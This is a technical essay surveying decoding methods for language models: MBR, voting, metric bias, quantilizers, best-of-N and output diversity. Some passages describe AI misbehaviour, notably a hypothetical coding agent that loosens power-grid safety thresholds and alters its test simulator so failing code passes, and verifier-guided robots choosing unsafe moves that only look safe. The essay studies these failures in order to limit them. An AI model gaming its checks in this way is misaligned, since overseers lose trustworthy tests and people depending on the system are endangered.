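In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each draw into a set, a graph or another simple structure and then calculate the best answer from the formula. The answer need not match any of the draws, and the amount of computation grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$. They tested this with 20 draws from each of four open models. The next table gives the average number of items wrongly added or left out on questions with several correct answers.

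| Model | One random draw | Greedy | Best of the 20 draws by MBR | Calculated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

On F1, a different measure of the overlap between two sets, the gain over greedy decoding was only 0.01 to 0.02. The gain on sets was largest when the draws differed most. On trivia questions with one correct answer, there was practically no gain. Qwen3-30B was wrong 41.4% of the time with MBR and 41.6% with greedy decoding. On such questions, the most likely string usually contains the most likely answer, so the two methods usually choose the same answer.

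The formula for sets can also return an empty set. Suppose a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and its three draws are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". No ocean appears in at least half of the draws, so the empty set minimises expected loss, at 1 compared with 1.33 for any one of the three oceans. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a useful way to abstain. A user who would rather have one correct ocean than none needs a loss that penalises omissions more heavily than additions.

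Speech recognition is a different test, because a recording has one correct transcript but a model can get it wrong in many ways. Jinnai sampled up to 64 transcripts of each recording and compared them using BLEU, which measures shared runs of words. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. On recordings of people reading English aloud, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.6% with greedy decoding, 3.1% with MBR over four samples and 2.9% with MBR over 16. With background noise as loud as the speech, MBR over 64 samples cut the rate from 8.1% to 5.7%. With two models from outside the Whisper family, MBR over eight samples was still slightly worse than greedy decoding.

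It did worse on noisy recordings of meetings, where the error rate rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of these recordings contain only a word or two, such as "yeah" or "hmm". BLEU gives "yeah" and "yes" a score of zero against each other, so the averages are almost useless for telling which candidate is better. The utility function causes this problem, and one that compares letters or sounds might avoid it.

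Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, where they used language models to mark errors in translations. If the stand-in marks no errors, the standard score is zero for any candidate that marks some, whether it marks one small error or ten serious ones. They replaced it with a score that falls gradually as the disagreement grows. With enough draws, MBR then located errors better than majority voting or the most probable annotation. In one example, the model gave a wrong annotation about 2,900 times the probability of the human annotation.

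### When the right answer is missing or goes unrecognised

The standard procedure can only return one of its own draws, so if every draw is wrong, the result is wrong too. Because the rule selects for the centre of the model's distribution, it doesn't correct a bias that all the draws share. As Jinnai points out, a model that tends to write sentences that are too short will still do so under MBR.

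Drawing more outputs, or more varied ones, helps up to a point. Wu and colleagues found that results improved as they raised the temperature, but fell sharply above 1.0 as the outputs themselves got worse. Some models' outputs vary so little that MBR has almost nothing to choose from. Jinnai found that random samples from Wav2Vec 2.0, an older kind of speech model, matched the greedy transcript unless the temperature was high enough to ruin the samples.

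Calculating a new answer, as Tomov and colleagues do, can get around the problem. Suppose three draws about the oceans are "Atlantic and Pacific", "Pacific and Arctic" and "Atlantic and Arctic". Each ocean appears in two of the three draws, so the formula returns all three oceans. That answer is correct, since Alaska has an Arctic coast, but none of the draws contained it in full. The method works when an answer divides into parts that make sense independently, and nobody has an equivalent formula for combining essays.

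More often, a good output is among the draws but the rule doesn't pick it. On a set of 1,000 English recordings, Jinnai measured an error rate of 4.2% for greedy decoding and 3.3% for MBR, but the best of the 64 draws for each recording averaged 1.3%. Finding a better selector is also hard. Two methods that used a separate language model to rank the same draws had error rates of 7.3% and 4.3%, both worse than greedy decoding.

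### When the draws share an error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them, it reaches the right answer in 70% of its draws. On the other 20, it reaches the right answer in 30% and the same wrong answer in 70%. A single draw is right 62% of the time. A majority vote over enough draws is right on all 80 and wrong on all 20, so its accuracy is 80%. Voting is better overall, but it gives every user the wrong answer on those 20 questions, whereas sampling would have given 30% of users the right one.

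*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this for majority votes. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the probability of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters can't lower it further.

How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 draws with a single draw on hard science problems, and found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of them. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) tested stronger models and found that the gains levelled off early and sometimes reversed, because a single attempt already solved most of the problems. It recommends saving the method for difficult problems. Together, these findings suggest that voting helps on problems where the model is unsure but still reaches the right answer more often than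 any other. Such problems are hard to pick out in advance. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried two obvious signals, agreement among a few draws and the spread of the next-token probabilities, and neither worked.

Agreement is a poor signal partly because reasoning models tend to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using nearly 75,000 draws on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to draws in which the model seemed confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain vote.

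Another option is to poll different models, but their errors overlap too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. According to the paper, no way of combining the answers without supervision can recover what the models jointly know. But a small set of questions with known answers might have been enough to identify the best model, which beat the vote.

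A system can also check the reasoning instead of counting the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does this because a shared bias can lead many agents to the same wrong answer. Checkers also make mistakes, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts *rescues*, where a check replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, separately from *regressions*, where it does the reverse. A method with 30 rescues and 25 regressions has the same net gain as one with five rescues and no regressions, but it replaces 25 right answers with wrong ones.

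### When the loss selects a compromise

A car is heading straight for an obstacle, and its model gives equal probability to swerving two metres left and two metres right. Under squared error, swerving left has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 4² = 8, and so does swerving right. Driving straight ahead is two metres from both and has an expected loss of 4. Minimising expected loss therefore sends the car into the obstacle, even though the model gave driving straight ahead zero probability.

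Restricting the choice to actual draws gives some protection, because no draw goes straight ahead. But the draw closest to the mean still has the lowest expected squared error, so if the swerves range from one metre to three, the car makes one of the narrowest. Eikema and colleagues describe the same effect in their two-humped distribution, where the sampled version of the rule typically picks a point at the edge of one hump.

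The most direct remedy is to correct the loss. The original measured the distance between steering paths, but it should depend on whether the car crashes. With a penalty of 100 for hitting the obstacle, driving straight ahead has an expected loss of 104, while either swerve still has an expected loss of 8. (A designer who cares mainly about the worst outcome would use a rule other than minimising expected loss.) Sampling a direction once would also avoid the obstacle here, since every draw is a workable plan, but drawing again every tenth of a second would not, because the lefts and rights would roughly cancel out.

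In text, the right penalty is harder to define. Eikema and colleagues tested how often ordinary similarity scores produce a compromise. For each of 3,000 prompts, they generated several kinds of reply, such as a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table, with 25 replies of each kind. They then checked whether the MBR winner was also the best reply of its own kind. The winner met this test in only 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, another learned measure.

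The paper proposes three repairs. The system can ignore comparisons between replies that score below a similarity threshold. It can sort the replies into groups and apply MBR only within the largest. Or it can give more weight to comparisons between replies of the same kind. Grouping raised the 36% by 37 percentage points and the 48% by 28. In effect, the grouped version picks the most common kind of reply, then chooses the wording that minimises expected loss within that group.

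The benefit in ordinary use is less certain. With 30 draws from the open model OLMo 2 13B, the similarity threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o on single-turn MT-Bench from 76.3% to 90.0%, or about 11 more wins on 80 questions. On two-turn conversations, the threshold lowered the rate from 71.3% to 70.0%, while weighting by kind raised it to 74.4%. On AlpacaEval, all versions scored within a point of one another. Eikema and colleagues also tested whether the gains were larger on prompts where the replies differed more in kind, as their explanation predicts, and found no clear trend.

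A compromise is sometimes the best answer. Someone estimating the cost of a repair may well want the mean of several estimates, and "it could be either A or B" can be the most accurate reply to an unsettled question.

### When the rule exploits the metric

Any utility function that a computer can calculate is an imperfect measure of what people want, so a rule that seeks the highest score will tend to choose outputs that the measure overrates. Researchers call this *metric bias*.

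In experiments by Soetedjo and colleagues, choosing translations by COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points over a baseline without MBR but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Choosing by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 and lowered BLEU by 1.4. The same pattern appeared with all five utility functions they tried, though choosing by COMET also raised the four remaining measures by smaller amounts, from 0.5 to 4.9 points.

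These improvements may be overstated, because the measures can share the same mistakes. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this by drawing 128 translations of each passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and having human raters mark the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing by a single learned metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and for some language pairs it was significantly worse. Some of these translations had scored as clear improvements on other learned metrics.

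In one example, a seller in a Chinese sentence says that an item hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two of the metrics favoured a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have it in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suspect this is because such metrics compare a candidate only with the other draws, not with the source sentence, so a fluent mistake that recurs in many draws scores well. Earlier studies with human raters had found that MBR beat greedy decoding. The results may differ because those gains came from fluency, which newer models already have.

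Evaluations that use the same metric to choose outputs and to score them are therefore weak evidence. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* has this weakness. Many metrics give a different score when the two texts are swapped, so the paper splits the MBR score into four parts: the comparison in each direction, a general weight for each candidate, and one for each stand-in. It then varies the influence of each part. Across 12 translation tests with 256 draws each, giving more weight to the reversed comparison lowered scores with BLEU but raised them, up to a point, with BERTScore. The best settings depended mainly on the metric and much less on the task. These results help us understand the metrics, but they don't show that readers would prefer the resulting translations. The span-level gains that Lyu and colleagues report have the same weakness, because they used their new score both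 to choose outputs and to evaluate them.

Soetedjo and colleagues try to remove the bias from the table of scores itself. They use singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into a sum of simple patterns, and keep only the strongest one or two. They reason that genuine agreement among the draws forms a broad pattern, while a metric's quirks appear as scattered noise. With BLEURT as the utility function, keeping one pattern lowered the BLEURT score by 1.0 and raised BLEU by 0.6. The method didn't help when BLEU was the utility function, and no human raters checked the results.

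Combining several metrics has better support. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the sampled translations separately by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Human raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors in translations chosen by the best combination of metrics than in those from greedy decoding. Different metrics overrate different things, so a translation has to do well on many of them to be chosen.

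The benefit of each extra metric or judge depends on how far their mistakes overlap. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\gamma$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share before relying on their agreement.

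## Does sampling help when the measure of quality is wrong?

Combining several metrics or judges makes a score more accurate, but the score is still a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Choosing the output with the highest score is risky, because an extreme score is more likely than an ordinary one to be a mistake. If the designer can't tell where the mistakes are, choosing randomly among high-scoring outputs can be safer than choosing the top one.

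### Why the top score is suspect

Economists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In its mildest form, the problem is only statistical. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent and both follow the same bell curve. Then an output that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better than average, and scoring error accounts for the other two. Choosing the highest-scoring output is still the best policy, even though its score will, on average, overstate its quality.

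Maximising a score can do real harm when raising it uses up something the score leaves out. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true value is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends up with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the optimiser started from $x = y = 3$, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started from $x = y = 2$, so maximising a proxy isn't always harmful.

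*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds and then alter the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. An agent acting at random would almost never manage this.

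Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable maximiser will do worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless its reward contains an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is too pessimistic for a model that has learnt a lot about what people like. A second theorem assumes that the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

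### The quantilizer and its guarantee

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*, which draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, ranked by estimated utility. The trusted distribution might be the actions a careful person would take, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates that person, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

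Write $P(y)$ for the trusted distribution. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring outputs until their probabilities add up to $q$, discards the rest, and divides by $q$ so that the remaining probabilities sum to one. No output can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$Q(y) \le \frac{P(y)}{q}$$

Now let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of an output, meaning any harm that the proxy fails to count. Multiplying both sides by $c(y)$ and adding up over all outputs gives

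$$\sum_y Q(y)\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_y P(y)\, c(y)$$

So the expected hidden harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the trusted distribution, however badly the proxy ranks the outputs.

Suppose one in a million replies to the burn question gives disastrous advice, and the proxy ranks that reply first because it is so fluent. A maximiser that can search every reply always picks it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks it with probability 0.000001/0.01, or once in 10,000 draws. If the disaster costs \$1 million, the expected cost per reply is \$1 under the trusted distribution, \$100 for the quantilizer and \$1 million for the maximiser.

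The earlier proof that randomising never beats the best fixed choice assumes the designer can assign probabilities to the possible errors, so it doesn't apply here. Here the designer knows only that the average hidden cost is small under the trusted distribution, and wants a guarantee that holds wherever the errors fall. *Another view of quantilizers* treats the errors as if an adversary had placed them. If a rule always picks the same rare output, the adversary can put all the hidden cost on that output. Taylor also proved that no rule with the same $1/q$ limit gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows.

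*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies similar reasoning to agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose 100 situations show a reward of at least 0.9, but in five of them the reading is false and the true reward is zero. An agent that chooses among the 100 at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A maximiser may settle permanently on one of the five false readings and get no true reward.

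### Best-of-N and the KL penalty

A language model has too many possible outputs to rank, so systems usually return the best of $N$ draws. This best-of-N method has a similar guarantee. The system can return an output $y$ only if it is among the $N$ draws, which has probability at most $N \times P(y)$. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most $N$ times that of a single draw. With $N = 100$, the system returns the disastrous reply about once in 10,000 attempts, just as the quantilizer does. With a million draws, it returns that reply 63% of the time.

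A KL penalty limits the same ratio if the system samples from the resulting target distribution. By the formula derived earlier, the target multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{R/\beta}$$

With $R = 1$, setting $\beta$ to 0.217 gives a limit of about 100, the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. The limit rises to about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, which is too high to give any protection.

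Marklund and colleagues prove that an intermediate amount of optimisation can be useful. Some combination of proxy reward and KL penalty does better than the best agent with no information, however little information the designer can convey. They call this Goldilocks' law, but the theorem doesn't give the right penalty for a particular case.

The protection also depends on sampling from the target. *When to use quantilization* warns that an agent can maximise a mixture of reward and closeness to human behaviour and still settle on one bad action. The mode of the KL-penalised target is this kind of choice, because it maximises $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. A system that outputs the mode can always give a one-in-a-million reply, even when the target gives that reply a low probability.

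### What happens in practice

In language models, selecting from too many samples can make answers worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25% noise in the preference labels, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Performance fell once $N$, the number of samples, exceeded 16.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four patterns as selection becomes stronger: true quality can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When quality rises and then falls, the paper recommends stopping at the peak by balancing the proxy reward against closeness to the reference distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that the reward model is uncertain about. The system can then still pick the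 top-scoring answer, which makes sense if it can estimate where its errors are. Randomising is more useful against errors that the system can't detect.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. They gave 60 simulated tasks to a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier predicted which would make the most progress without breaking a safety rule. They then introduced errors into the verifier, either by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

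On average, a flawed verifier was better than none, but it helped less than an accurate one. With an accurate verifier, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the flawed verifiers, safe completion rose to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%.

Some results sharply reversed the average trend. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the verifier had noisy positions, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the problem clearly, and each figure comes from only ten runs. Broader evidence comes from a rule that rejected every movement the verifier classified as unsafe. When they applied this rule to the same recorded decisions, it let through 95 unsafe movements with five candidates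 and 161 with 75, because the larger search found more movements that only looked safe.

They also tested a softer rule, which draws among the 75 candidates with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. This approximates sampling from a KL-penalised target. The table shows the softer rule's results at the setting they highlight for each kind of error.

| Error in the verifier | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, softer rule | Violations, top score | Violations, softer rule |
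|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are modest. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a difference of four percentage points could be partly chance. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also makes the softer rule look better than it would in use. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit because it ignored useful information in the scores.

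Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

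### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends on disasters being rare in the trusted distribution. If 1% of its outputs are disastrous and the proxy ranks them all at the top, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ samples only from those outputs and produces a disaster every time. A model already trained on a flawed reward is therefore a poor choice of trusted distribution, because errors that earn high reward may already be common in its outputs.

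Even a model trained only on human writing might give unsafe answers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking such a model how a good person would do a task, then returning the best of many answers. But stronger selection favours answers that are rarer under the original distribution, and some of these might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI. One reader replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from. This is a fair defence, but it makes the quality of that model the central issue.

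The designer also has to choose $q$, which requires an estimate of the average hidden cost. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 points. If outputs from the whole distribution score 5 on average, the top 10% score 8 and the top 1% score 9, then the guaranteed true values are

- 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 for imitation,
- 8 − 0.1/0.1 = 7 for $q = 0.1$, and
- 9 − 0.1/0.01 = −1 for $q = 0.01$.

The middle setting has the best guarantee. But if the true hidden cost is ten times the estimate, the middle setting's guarantee drops to −2, and imitation becomes the safest choice, with a guarantee of 4.

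Carey shows that the argument also requires a limit on hidden benefits. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because the discarded outputs may have had large hidden benefits that offset large hidden harms in the remaining ones. If hidden harms have a fixed maximum but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or ordinary maximisation has the best guarantee.

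An agent might also satisfy the rule by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's results, argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is sufficiently unusual under the trusted distribution. That may not hold for a coding agent, since programmers often write optimisation software. The rule also gives an agent no particular reason to remain a quantilizer when it modifies itself.

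### Repeated decisions

The risk adds up with use. If one draw in 10,000 is a disaster, a service that answers a million requests a day would average 100 disasters a day, compared with one a day if it sampled from the trusted distribution.

The $1/q$ factor can also multiply when decisions build on one another. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, with $q = 0.1$, can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A language model that quantilized each token separately would have no useful guarantee within a sentence. Ranking complete plans or answers keeps the factor at 10, but the system must generate and evaluate them before it acts. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent.

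### The loss of usefulness

The limit on rare disasters also applies to rare successes. If a correct solution to a research problem appears once in a billion draws, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will produce it at most once in ten million. Choosing the best of 100 draws instead of taking one requires 100 times as much computation and provides only about $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably gain more by training a larger model for longer.

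Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar judgement in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They discuss quantilizers as a defence against flawed rewards when nobody can detect the bad behaviour during training. They don't expect the method to be worthwhile. They expect a "significant performance cost", because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. This was a prediction, not an experimental result, and they note that most methods for limiting optimisation had not been tested in frontier systems.

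The robot experiments suggest that whether sampling hurts performance depends on the quality of the score. With flawed verifiers, the softer rule completed more tasks safely than the rule that always took the top score, so there was no trade-off between safety and performance at those settings. With an accurate verifier, randomising among the candidates would only have replaced better movements with worse ones.

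## When is variety across answers worth having?

Ten different answers are often more useful than the best answer repeated ten times, even when an accurate score can identify the best one. One user may want several options, such as names for a horse. Many users may each want something the others haven't received, such as a slogan for a shop. A system searching for a proof or a working program is also more likely to find one if its attempts differ.

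### Why a loss on single outputs misses variety

In all these cases, the value of an answer depends on which other answers exist. A loss on single outputs, like the average reward in training, scores each answer separately, so it gives no credit for variety.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, propose a score for the whole set of answers that one user sees. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability $p$, called the user's patience. An answer counts only if it offers something that the earlier ones didn't. Let $u_i$ be the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and let $n_i$ be 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The value of $k$ answers is then

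$$\frac{1-p}{1-p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Suppose model A gives the same answer, of quality 8, ten times, while model B gives ten different answers of quality 6. With $p = 0.8$, the benchmark's setting, A scores about 1.8 and B scores 6. With $p = 0$, the user reads only one answer, so A scores 8 and B scores 6. Most benchmarks are like this second case. Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of 67 recent benchmark papers judged models on a single answer.

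For search, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which kind of problem it has. Always using A is the best policy for one attempt, but its success rate is 60% whether the model gets one attempt or ten. Choosing between A and B by a coin toss before each attempt succeeds only 50% of the time on the first attempt but 99.9% of the time within ten. Trying each method once solves every problem within two attempts.

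When many people use the same model, the loss has to include what the others receive. A slogan that deserves 9 out of 10 is worth much less to a bakery if the bakery across the street gets it too. This doesn't apply to every answer, since the correct dose of a medicine is just as useful however many people receive it. (Uniformity causes a different problem when employers or lenders share a model and all of them reject the same applicant.)

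### How narrow are current models?

Sampling can't provide more variety than the model's distribution contains, which is often very little. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, for a random weekday in 100 separate requests. About 80% of the answers were "Wednesday". When they asked Gemma-3-27B for a random city, four cities made up 74% of the answers.

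NoveltyBench covers more ordinary requests, with 100 prompts written for the benchmark and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1. To count the distinct answers, they trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs. Two answers count as distinct if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate.

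| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Value of the set, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same family. The smallest Llama model gave the most, but many of them were poor, so its answers as a set were worth less than the largest Llama model's.

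Eight of the benchmark's creators also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most models. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sample replies. Eight colleagues at one university are a small comparison group, but the answers of a larger, more diverse group would probably have varied even more.

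Different models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. It represented the meaning of each answer as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

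These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues give a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, which mostly respond to different requests, but describe it as only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measuring pairs of the original answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but the answers are still more similar than that alone would explain.

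Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original answers available to them, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. This makes the example look even less varied, with one dominant idea instead of two. But time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. A fair comparison needs human answers, which are becoming difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

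### Can a model sample when asked to?

A user who wants variety might ask the model to choose at random. When Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results were very uneven. Asking for randomness still works badly, as the experiments with matching pennies showed. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told recent Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and B almost all the rest. An attacker who noticed this could target one of the other two servers and avoid inspection 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices were truly even.

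Changing the temperature, top-p or top-k didn't fix the problem in their tests of Qwen3 models. The model's choices also depended on the order of the options. It favoured "up" when the prompt listed left, right, up, down and fire, but favoured "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" came first.

Much of the bias seems to arise after pretraining. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the reasoning version of OLMo3-7B gave 3 a probability of 69%, while the base version gave every digit between about 6% and 14%. Renda and colleagues had already found that training older models to follow instructions increased the error.

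Gu and colleagues also found that strong models, when given a random number, can usually turn it into a correct draw from a simple distribution. The random-number tool that Foster recommends therefore suits a choice among known options, such as weekdays, but it can't directly help with a request for a random joke, because there is no complete list of jokes to choose from.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

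The simplest remedy is to keep the earlier answers in the conversation and ask for a different one. In NoveltyBench, this brought three leading models roughly up to the variety of the eight human writers. Rephrasing the request, or telling the model to give each user a novel answer, helped only a little. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that prompts asking for originality spread the vectors out more but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify did fall, from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts.

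*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers at once, each with its probability, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". When a model has collapsed onto one joke, five separate requests may produce that joke five times. Asking for five jokes together changes the mode, because a list of five identical jokes is very unlikely. Even a model that always gives its most probable reply will then write five different ones. A user who wants rarer answers can ask for ones with probabilities below a chosen limit.

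In creative writing, this raised measured diversity to 1.6–2.1 times that of direct requests, and human ratings improved by 25.7%. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, which later training had narrowed, and more capable models benefited more. But quality fell when the prompt asked for too many answers at once, so a large collection takes several requests. If each user sees only one of the five answers, the system writes about five times as much text as it uses.

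The model writes the stated probabilities as text, and they may not be the odds a user wants. In one example, a model asked to name a US state gives California 25% and Alaska 17%, while an even choice among the 50 states would give each 2%. If the goal is an even spread, the system should ignore these numbers and choose from the list with its own random number generator.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write its own random string and then use it to make a choice. Suppose the model is choosing a day of the week and writes "k7Qz". The ASCII codes for these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by seven leaves a remainder of 1, so if Monday is 0, the answer is Tuesday.

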